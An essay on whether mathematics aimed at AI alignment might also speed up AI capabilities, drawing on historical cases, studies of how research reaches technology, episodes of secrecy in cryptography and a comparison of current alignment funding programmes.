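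In the 1960s an engineer called Gordon Lang was designing modems, which send data over noisy telephone lines. He described each signal by a list of numbers, which made it a point in space that noise could move a short distance in any direction. A receiver can tell the signals apart if the spheres around these points don't overlap, and the line carries the most data when the spheres are packed as tightly as possible. In the 1970s Lang built a modem that used a very dense arrangement in eight dimensions, called E8. He needed only the arrangement, so Maryna Viazovska's 2016 proof that no packing in eight dimensions is denser wouldn't have changed the modem even if it had come earlier.

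Lang learned the mathematics partly from the geometer Donald Coxeter, who was reportedly "appalled that his beautiful theories had been sullied in this way". Coxeter could have declined to explain them, but that would probably only have delayed Lang until he understood the mathematics on his own.

Even in a collection about unplanned impact, some mathematicians foresaw roughly how their work would be used. Riemann foresaw that his curved spaces could model the physical world. Jakob Bernoulli recognised that probability applied to much more than gambling, and his law of large numbers, published in 1713, helped persuade insurance companies that selling more policies would make them safer. William Rowan Hamilton expected quaternions, the four-dimensional numbers he discovered in 1843, to be useful in geometry, mechanics and optics. They are now used mainly to calculate rotations in robotics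 and computer graphics. Hamilton couldn't have predicted computer games, but his expectations in 1843 would have been a useful guide to what quaternions were good for.

Topology, the study of properties of shapes that don't depend on distance, fits Rowlett's conclusion better. It goes back to Euler's 1735 work on the bridges of Königsberg, and for most of the time since, mathematicians studied it without expecting it to be useful. In the 1990s, applications began to appear in many fields at once, including studying knotted DNA and finding gaps in mobile phone coverage. A forecast based on topology's first 250 years would have badly underestimated how useful it would be in the next 20.

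Rowlett chose these stories because they are surprising, so they show that mathematics can turn out to be unexpectedly useful but not how often this happens. Far more theorems looked useless and stayed useless, but journals would not publish a collection of them. A funder also doesn't need the guarantee that Rowlett rules out, since a rough probability would be enough to choose between two projects.

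### Project Hindsight and TRACES

Two American studies in the 1960s tried to trace the origins of inventions more systematically and reached opposite conclusions about research done without a practical aim.

The first was a study of 20 weapon systems and other major pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles. Its final report is *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969). Teams of specialists compared each system with its predecessor and traced the improvements to 710 documented "events", each consisting of a new idea and the work that first tested it. About 9% of the events were in science and the rest in technology. Two events, about 0.3%, came from undirected research, meaning research that aimed only to extend knowledge.

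The study also found that basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a system, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Over 85% of the technological events happened after a group working on an application had defined the problem. *Project Hindsight*, a 1967 article in *Science* by Sherwin and Isenson, reports that only 10% of the innovations behind the new systems existed when engineers designed the older ones, 10 to 20 years earlier.

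The Hindsight report singles out four sets of scientific events because so many systems relied on them. One of these sets was information theory and filter theory, the mathematics of sending signals and separating them from noise. Most of the research in the four sets was not part of any weapons project, but the people guiding it knew in detail what problems design engineers had. A funder could have foreseen military uses for this mathematics by asking the people guiding the research.

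*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) was the National Science Foundation's answer to Hindsight, according to a comparison of the two studies in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* (2019). It covers five civilian innovations: magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory), the video tape recorder, oral contraceptives, the electron microscope and matrix isolation (a chemistry technique). TRACES went back as far as the 1850s, whereas Hindsight went back only about 20 years. About 70% of the events in TRACES were "non-mission" research, roughly what Hindsight called undirected, and this research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

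The difference in period explains some of the disagreement between the studies, but not all of it. According to the figures in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine*, 70% of the non-mission events had already happened 20 years before the innovation, so a study with Hindsight's window would have missed them. Of every 100 TRACES events, 70 are non-mission, and a 20-year window would keep 30% of those, or 21. Even if it kept all 30 of the other events, non-mission research would make up 21 out of 51, or 41%, which is more than a hundred times Hindsight's 0.3%.

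The rest must come from other differences. One study was about weapons and the other about civilian products, and they classified research differently. The Defense Department paid for the study that favoured research with a military purpose, and the study that favoured pure research came from an agency that funds pure research. Hindsight also gave every event the same weight. *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* considers it fair to criticise this as a bias, since one of the few events from basic science was the transistor. The same problem affects any estimate of side effects. If 700 theorems have no effect on AI and one is as important as the transistor, the typical *c* is zero but the average is large.

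Neither study could count the oldest mathematics. Euler's theorem was too early even for TRACES, and the Hindsight report suggests that a major benefit of undirected research comes through what engineers learn as undergraduates, such as Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations. If so, a successful theorem eventually becomes so familiar that nobody records it as a cause of later work.

Both studies also worked backwards from successful inventions. They can show what share of the useful ideas came from pure research, but a funder wants to know what share of pure research becomes useful, and when. These shares can be very different. If 70 of the 100 ideas behind an invention came from pure research, but pure research produced 70,000 ideas in the same period, only 0.1% of them contributed to the invention.

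### Citations between papers and patents

Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones measured the shortest chains of citations from patents to papers and from papers to patents in *The Dual Frontier* (2017), using 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research papers. A paper that a patent cites directly has a distance of 1. If no patent cites a paper directly, but a patent cites another paper that does, its distance is 2.

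Of the papers cited at least once, 80% were linked in this way to a later patent, and 61% of patents were linked to an earlier paper. Most of these papers were two to four steps from a patent. The distance varied greatly by field, and parts of computer science were very close to patents while mathematics was among the furthest away.

The 80% figure makes it hard to believe that any large branch of mathematics will stay unconnected to technology forever. However, a chain of citations is much weaker than a chain of causes, because an author may cite a paper out of politeness or for a definition that appears in many other places. AI companies also share many methods through preprints and code, or keep them secret, so patents probably omit much of what matters to *c*. The distances are most useful as evidence about time. Each step requires someone to read the earlier work, use it and publish,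 so mathematics several steps from a patent usually has several such delays ahead of it.

Some papers take much longer than others to become widely cited. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2015), Qing Ke and colleagues looked for such papers among 22 million published over more than a century. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year. For each year in between, they calculate how far the paper fell below the line and divide by that year's citations, or by 1 if there were none. The sum of these values is the paper's beauty coefficient. If a paper gets no citations for ten years and then 10 in the next, the line rises by one a year and the coefficient is 1 + 2 + … + 9 = 45. A paper whose citations rose steadily from 0 to 10 would score 0.

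Ke and colleagues found no sharp boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, and concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Many of the sleeping beauties became important in a discipline other than their own, which is the kind of event a specialist is least likely to predict. One of the most extreme examples is a mathematical paper from 1901 by Karl Pearson on what people now call principal components, the technique Ren and colleagues used to score the capabilities of language models. Its citations took off only around 2002, but Harold Hotelling had developed the same method in 1933, and people had been using it for decades by 2002. Citations to Pearson's paper therefore greatly exaggerate how long his idea lay unused. The coefficient also identifies a sleeping beauty only after its citations rise, so a funder can't use it to pick one out beforehand.

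### Fifty years and five

None of this evidence suggests that anyone can predict what a branch of mathematics will be used for in 50 years. But using it to advance capabilities reduces the safety margin only if that happens before dangerous AI arrives. A forecast therefore only needs to cover C, the time left until then, which may be much shorter than 50 years.

A simple model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that one result needs a single further step before engineers can use it, and that the step could happen at any time, after 50 years on average. Another result needs two steps, one after the other, which take 25 years each on average. The probability that engineers are using the first result after *t* years is

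1 − e^(−*t*/50),

and for the second it is

1 − e^(−*t*/25)(1 + *t*/25).

| Years | One step of 50 years | Two steps of 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.5% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 18% | 6% |
| 50 | 63% | 59% |

Over 50 years, the two results are almost equally likely to be used, and a forecaster would have no good reason to call either one safe. Over five years, the first is about five times as likely to be used as the second, though neither is likely to be. These numbers are invented, but in general, the more separate things that have to happen before a result can be used, the more confidently a forecaster can predict that it won't be used soon.

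The historical surprises should matter more to someone who agrees with Kosoy that dangerous AI is still several decades away than to someone who expects it within five years. Hardy's forecast about number theory eventually failed, but it held for thirty years.

Being further from use lowers *a* too, as it does in agent foundations. If the second result in the table also needs two steps before it helps alignment researchers, it has a 1.8% chance of helping them within five years.

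Better candidates are results that answer a question alignment researchers have stated exactly and no capability researcher has asked. The table of famous cases and Hindsight's figure of 85% both suggest that mathematics tends to be used quickly once someone has a well-defined problem for it. A funder could therefore list the problems that AI engineers are trying to solve today and ask whether a theorem would help with any of them, rather than try to imagine every possible use of it. A proof that a certain rule for cooperation always defects would pass this test. Gu and Dao's work on state space models would have failed it immediately, because many engineers wanted networks that remember long texts.

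This test can go wrong in at least three ways. Companies keep many of their problems secret. The problems they discuss can be so broad, like making training cheaper, that almost any theorem about learning might help. And a new problem can appear suddenly, as it did at GCHQ, and an old theorem may then be in use within three years. A favourable verdict therefore holds only for a short time. The designers of H3, for example, were using the work on induction heads within about a year.

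### When AI systems search the literature

The delay before mathematics is put to use has roughly three parts. Someone has to state the problem, then find mathematics that solves it, then build something that works. AI systems that search the literature mainly shorten the second part, by pointing any engineer to relevant mathematics, as Grossmann did for Einstein and Coxeter did for Lang.

Researchers were searching for missed connections before language models existed. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers described how fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others described unusually viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation in the fingers. The two groups of papers hardly cited each other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small clinical trial later gave the idea some support. In October 2025 researchers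 used OpenAI's GPT-5 to find published solutions to several problems posed by Paul Erdős that a website for mathematicians still listed as open. An OpenAI executive first announced these as new solutions by the model, and withdrew the claim after mathematicians objected. Finding the old papers was still useful, because the mathematician who runs the site hadn't known about them.

AI literature search should shorten the delay by the largest proportion when people have already stated the problem clearly. Suppose that a piece of mathematics would normally wait 20 years for someone to state a problem it solves, eight more for someone to make the connection and two for engineers to build something. If AI makes the connection at once, the delay falls from 30 years to 22. If the problem has already been stated, the delay falls from ten years to two. At present capability research has more clearly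 stated problems, because engineers can describe what they want as a lower loss or a smaller bill, while Beren's main worry about alignment is that its problems may not be formal enough. Better search could therefore favour capabilities for a while, although nobody has measured this.

It would do so mostly by making existing mathematics easier to find, and a mathematician can't prevent that by declining to prove something new. A new theorem might matter less than before. Cormack's case shows that a capable person with a clear problem can rediscover the mathematics, and AI systems may soon do this routinely. If an engineer's AI could prove a theorem in a week, a mathematician who publishes it first saves the engineer at most a week, so *c* is very small. The same holds for *a* if alignment researchers have equally good systems. Mathematicians could then contribute more to alignment by stating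 its problems precisely than by proving theorems, but an engineer's AI would need the same precise statement if the problem turned out to have a capability use.

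## Acting on an uncertain sort: funding, publication and secrecy

A funder who compares each proposal with the problems engineers are working on will sometimes fund a harmful project and sometimes reject a harmless one. Whether the comparison is still worth making depends on how much damage the harmful projects do.

Suppose 100 projects each add 1 unit to the safety margin, but 10 of them also reduce it by L units by bringing dangerous AI closer. Funding all of them changes the margin by 100 − 10L. Now suppose a filter rejects 7 of the 10 harmful projects and 18 of the 90 harmless ones. The remaining 75 include 3 harmful ones, so funding them changes the margin by 75 − 3L. The filter prevents 7L units of harm but loses 25 units of benefit, so it helps only if L is above about 3.6.

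| L | Fund all 100 | Fund the 75 that pass | Fund 100 that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 69 | 92 |
| 20 | −100 | 15 | 20 |

With an L of 2, the filter catches most of the harmful projects but still leaves the funder worse off than having no filter. With an L of 20, it turns a damaging programme into a useful one. Above 25, even the projects that pass do more harm than good, and the funder should keep the money until someone builds a better filter. Of the 25 rejected projects, 18 are harmless, so most of the researchers who complain about their rejection will be right that their own work is harmless, though the funder may still be right to use the filter.

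The last column of the table assumes that plenty of similar proposals are waiting, so the funder can screen about 133 and fund the 100 that pass, of which 4 are harmful. The total is 100 − 4L, which beats funding 100 unscreened projects whenever L is above zero. Rejecting harmless work therefore loses much value mainly when good researchers are scarcer than money. This seems to be true in alignment, at least for new organisations. The founders of Resolution, the non-profit that grew partly out of Timaeus, write that one thing holding back funding is a shortage of experienced people to start such organisations.

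Some harmful projects will probably do more harm than others. Suppose that the ten together do 200 units of harm, as they do when L is 20, but that one does 182 units and the others do 2 each. If the worst project is among the seven that the filter rejects, the total is 75 − 6 = 69. If it passes, the total is 75 − 186 = −111. With a 70% chance of rejecting it, the average is still 15. If the worst project is harder to recognise than the rest and that chance is only 30%, the average falls to −57, even though the filter still rejects seven of the ten harmful projects.

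When a few results do most of the harm, a filter's overall success rate is a poor measure of its value. The funder needs to know how the filter performs on the most harmful results, and there are too few of those to test it on. Soares's warning about unusual research makes this more worrying, because reviewers have the least experience of judging projects that resemble nothing else.

### The NSA and academic cryptography

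The US government once tried to hold back academic research on the mathematics of cryptography. The National Security Agency (NSA) reads other countries' messages and protects American ones. Published work on ciphers could make foreign messages harder to read, but it could also protect banks, companies and private citizens.

In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. The following spring, NSA officials suggested to the National Science Foundation that the foundation had no authority to fund cryptography. The foundation knew of no law preventing it from doing so and continued. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote as a private member to the IEEE, the engineering society that had published their paper. He warned that publishing such research, or presenting it to foreigners, might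 break arms export regulations. The NSA denied having asked him to write.

The IEEE told authors for its upcoming conference at Cornell University that they were responsible for obeying the law. Lawyers at Stanford thought Hellman would be easier to defend than his students, so he gave their talks while they stood beside him. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had offered readers of *Scientific American* copies of their report on RSA, and thousands had asked for one. They held back the copies for some months while lawyers considered the letter. The RSA paper appeared in a journal in February 1978.

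The government then used a 1951 act that lets it order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret. In April 1978 it sent such orders to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed a cipher device, and to Carl Nicolai and three fellow inventors of a cheap voice scrambler. They protested publicly. The government withdrew Davida's order within two months and Nicolai's within about six.

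The NSA could also influence research through funding. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Adleman that it would not fund part of his proposed research because the NSA wanted to fund it. He objected, fearing that the NSA would then control what he could publish.

By then the NSA's director, Bobby Inman, was asking academics for a compromise. In February 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that authors send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which authors would be free to refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers submitted their papers, and the NSA seldom asked for changes.

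The compromise did not cover patents, which led to another episode in 1987. Adi Shamir and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel had invented a way for people to prove their identity without revealing the secret that identifies them. A toy version uses the number 33, whose factors are supposed to be secret.

1. Alice's secret is 5. She publishes its square, 25.
2. To identify herself, she picks a random number, say 7, squares it and divides by 33. She sends the remainder, 16.
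3. The checker asks either for the random number or for the random number multiplied by the secret.
4. In the first case she sends 7, and the checker confirms that 7² leaves 16. In the second she sends 2, the remainder of 35. The checker confirms that 2² = 4 is also the remainder of 16 × 25 = 400.

The checker never sees the 5. An impostor can prepare for either request but not both, so they have about a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 rounds.

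In January 1987, at the US Army's request, the Patent Office ordered the inventors to keep this method secret and to warn any Americans they had told about it. The inventors were not American, had done the work in Israel, and had already lectured on it abroad. The government withdrew the order within weeks, reportedly after the NSA intervened.

None of these measures delayed a theorem by more than a few months, because in each case people who wanted to publish the result already had it. The government influenced products for longer, through the export controls of the 1990s, but these also largely failed in the end.

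### Longer secrets at GCHQ and IBM

Secrecy lasted much longer when everyone who knew the result had agreed to it. At GCHQ, Cocks found the method now called RSA in 1973, and his colleague Malcolm Williamson discovered what is now called Diffie-Hellman key exchange a year later. They and Ellis kept the work secret until the agency made it public in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

GCHQ kept Cocks's method secret for 24 years, but outsiders rediscovered it after four years and Williamson's after about two. GCHQ could not have extended these delays, because it had no influence over researchers in California and Massachusetts who did not know that it had anything to hide. It also gained little from its lead, because the computers of the time were slow and it made little use of the methods for years.

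IBM kept a more useful secret while designing the cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard. In 1974 its engineers discovered that an attacker could encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and work out the key by studying how the differences pass through the cipher. They strengthened the design against this attack and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the attack secret. Eli Biham and Shamir published the method in 1990, and one of IBM's designers confirmed in 1994 that the company had known about it since 1974.

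For 16 years, the standard protected its users from an attack that hardly anyone knew about. In the terms used for alignment, IBM kept much of *a* and avoided most of *c*. But designers of other ciphers in the 1980s had not heard of the attack, so they could not defend against it, and some of their ciphers turned out to be weak.

A delay of two to four years is short in the history of cryptography, but it could cover all the time that matters for AI. If dangerous AI is three years away and a capability researcher would need four years to rediscover a withheld theorem, withholding it reduces *c* to zero. The protection would end much sooner if an AI system could prove the theorem as soon as someone asked it the right question.

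### How current programmes choose

Private funders can decide whom to pay and on what terms, though they can't issue secrecy orders. Several programmes now fund mathematics aimed at alignment, but they differ in whether they consider side effects.

UK AISI launched its Alignment Project in 2025. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, it began with £15 million and support from the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business, among others. Resolution's founders, some of whom ran the project, now put its funding at £30 million. It offers grants, computing power and venture capital for "commercial alignment solutions". At the launch, the government justified the funding by arguing that solving alignment "removes one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", which Nielsen regards as a danger of alignment research.

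The project invites work by research area. UK AISI's agenda for learning theory groups questions by the stage at which learning could go wrong and separates established problems from new ones, but it does not sort them by their side effects on capabilities. One question is which optimisers and network designs favour helpful over deceptive behaviour. Another is why networks stay accurate when developers store their parameters with far fewer digits, a technique that makes models cheaper to run. AISI has an alignment reason for asking the second question, since it wants to know whether the gaps between theory and engineering practice are harmless. But a reviewer who considered side effects would treat the two questions very differently, and AISI's assessors may do this when they choose between applications.

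The Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), announced in September 2026, selects people more than topics. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, reports that it has an initial $10 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving and will bring up to 30 mathematics professors to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester. They will learn from and work with the people who develop the most advanced models. Critch and Jacob Tsimerman founded the institute. Jackson, in *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit*, writes that Tsimerman had announced a job at OpenAI but founded MAISI instead, though the institute will cooperate with OpenAI and other AI companies.

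MAISI's first full semester begins in January 2027, and it intends to publish fast. According to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, it will bypass peer review when necessary and release ideas as lecture notes or blog posts. Tsimerman says MAISI would be "thrilled to be scooped". This attitude removes the wish for credit, which is a bad reason to publish, but it doesn't slow the release of a dangerous result. Neither Be Giant nor Hemmadi reports any check for side effects, though MAISI may have one, and Critch has thought about the problem for longer than most. If MAISI follows the advice he gave with his 2020 ratings, it will choose its applications carefully and publish nearly everything.

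Levine's invitation is organised by mathematical field. The AI audit of his problems tested their relevance to safety, and it would be easy to add a question about who else would want the answers. In a comment on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a forum post by an academic mathematician, Levine describes the collection as a public hub with eight research agendas. It also accepts unpublished manuscripts, so a solution could become public at the same time as it reaches the first person able to assess it.

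Resolution, which launched as Sequent, has the clearest policy on side effects. Its founders promise a dual-use review before publication, but they don't explain in the announcement who will carry it out, what would make a result fail or what would happen to one that failed. They hope to raise $100–150 million at first and to employ 40–80 people within two years. They plan to give a handful of research directors a lot of freedom over what their teams study, so publication may be the main point at which anyone outside the team looks for side effects. The review has to be good, because Resolution wants its theory to change how companies train their largest models, and theory that can do that is likely to have other uses.

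ARIA is spending up to £7.5 million on 15 small mathematical projects alongside its Safeguarded AI programme. It hopes the programme will make the economic and social benefits of advanced AI available with as little risk as possible.

The most explicit screen on the choice of projects comes from one group of mentors at MATS, a ten-week research fellowship in Berkeley. The group wants to improve AI systems' reasoning on questions that have no checkable answer. It acknowledges that many of the AI skills useful for safety also create the danger, so it looks for skills that are good for the future and that companies' ordinary training is unlikely to improve much. Most mentors in MATS's theory track select applicants for mathematical ability and fit, which one mentor describes as roughly philosophical skill multiplied by mathematical skill.

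This screen avoids wasting effort on what companies would do anyway, but it doesn't keep *c* low by itself. If nobody else was about to improve a skill, any capability benefit from improving it also would not have happened otherwise. The screen therefore depends mostly on its other condition, that the skill does more good than harm, which people find hard to judge.

### Where else the mathematicians would go

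*Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* reports that leading mathematicians are moving to AI companies without having thought about the risk of catastrophe for even five minutes. It suggests that persuading many of them not to go would be much easier than turning them into alignment researchers. One commenter fears that recruiting more people makes the field less wise on average, because the people who understood the strategic problem best mostly arrived early.

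For a programme like MAISI, what the mathematicians would otherwise be doing may affect the margin more than which theorems they work on. Suppose that a mathematician would bring dangerous AI two weeks closer by working for an AI company, and one week closer by working on alignment. Taking the alignment job then delays dangerous AI by a week if the mathematician would otherwise have joined the company, but brings it a week closer if they would have stayed in number theory. And if a semester among AI developers leads to a job at one of their companies, the institute will have indirectly brought dangerous AI closer in a way that no check on its publications would detect.

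### Choosing branches, projects or results

The example of 100 projects, again with invented figures, can also be used to compare the points at which a funder might intervene. Suppose 50 projects are about idealised agents and one of them is harmful, while the other 50 are about neural networks and nine of them are harmful. A funder who pays only for the projects about agents changes the margin by 50 − L.

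Alternatively, the funder pays for everything and asks reviewers to read the results before publication. Because they can see the finished theorems, they recognise 9 of the 10 harmful results, but they also wrongly hold back 9 of the 90 harmless ones. A small circle of alignment researchers can still read the 18 withheld results, which keeps half of their benefit. The total is then 82 + 9 − L, or 91 − L. If 3 of the 9 withheld harmful results leak, the total is 91 − 4L.

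| Policy | L = 2 | L = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund and publish everything | 80 | −100 |
| Fund only the branch about agents | 48 | 30 |
| Screen projects before funding them | 69 | 15 |
| Review results, with no leaks | 89 | 71 |
| Review results, with three harmful leaks | 83 | 11 |

Choosing by branch gives up half of the benefit, but when L is above 12.5 it still beats screening individual projects, because the branch contains so few harmful ones. It also takes little effort, and a researcher can't evade it with a well-written proposal. It would be a bad policy if the research on neural networks included most of what alignment needs, but the example rules this out by assuming that every project has the same benefit.

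Screening projects lets a funder support narrow research on how fast further training erases a model's safety constraints without also funding work on a better learning-rate schedule. Unlike the other policies, screening also allows a compromise in which a project is changed before it begins. However, screening relies on proposals, and good mathematicians often end up proving something other than what they proposed.

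Review before publication does best in the table as long as nothing leaks. It can't undo the indirect effects of doing the work, since the people who proved a theorem will remember it when they change jobs. It also needs a group of readers who can use the withheld results and keep them private, as IBM's engineers did. MIRI's experience with nondisclosure shows that such an arrangement reduces criticism and makes recruiting harder. A fixed delay would do less harm than permanent secrecy, and reviewers could release impossibility results at once, since those give engineers the least to build. These arrangements are hard to combine with posting lecture notes in the same week as the lecture.

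Reviewers would also know less than the NSA's did. The agency employed expert cryptographers and knew which ciphers governments were using, so it could tell whether a paper threatened anything, though it had an incentive to suppress too much. AI companies employ the people best able to judge whether a theorem would speed up training, but these companies keep their methods secret and would profit from the theorem. Asking their employees for an opinion means showing them the result. Soares's proposal to share closed work only with people who have promised not to use it for capabilities would reduce this risk, but a reviewer who learns that a training method works can't easily forget it when they return to their own project.
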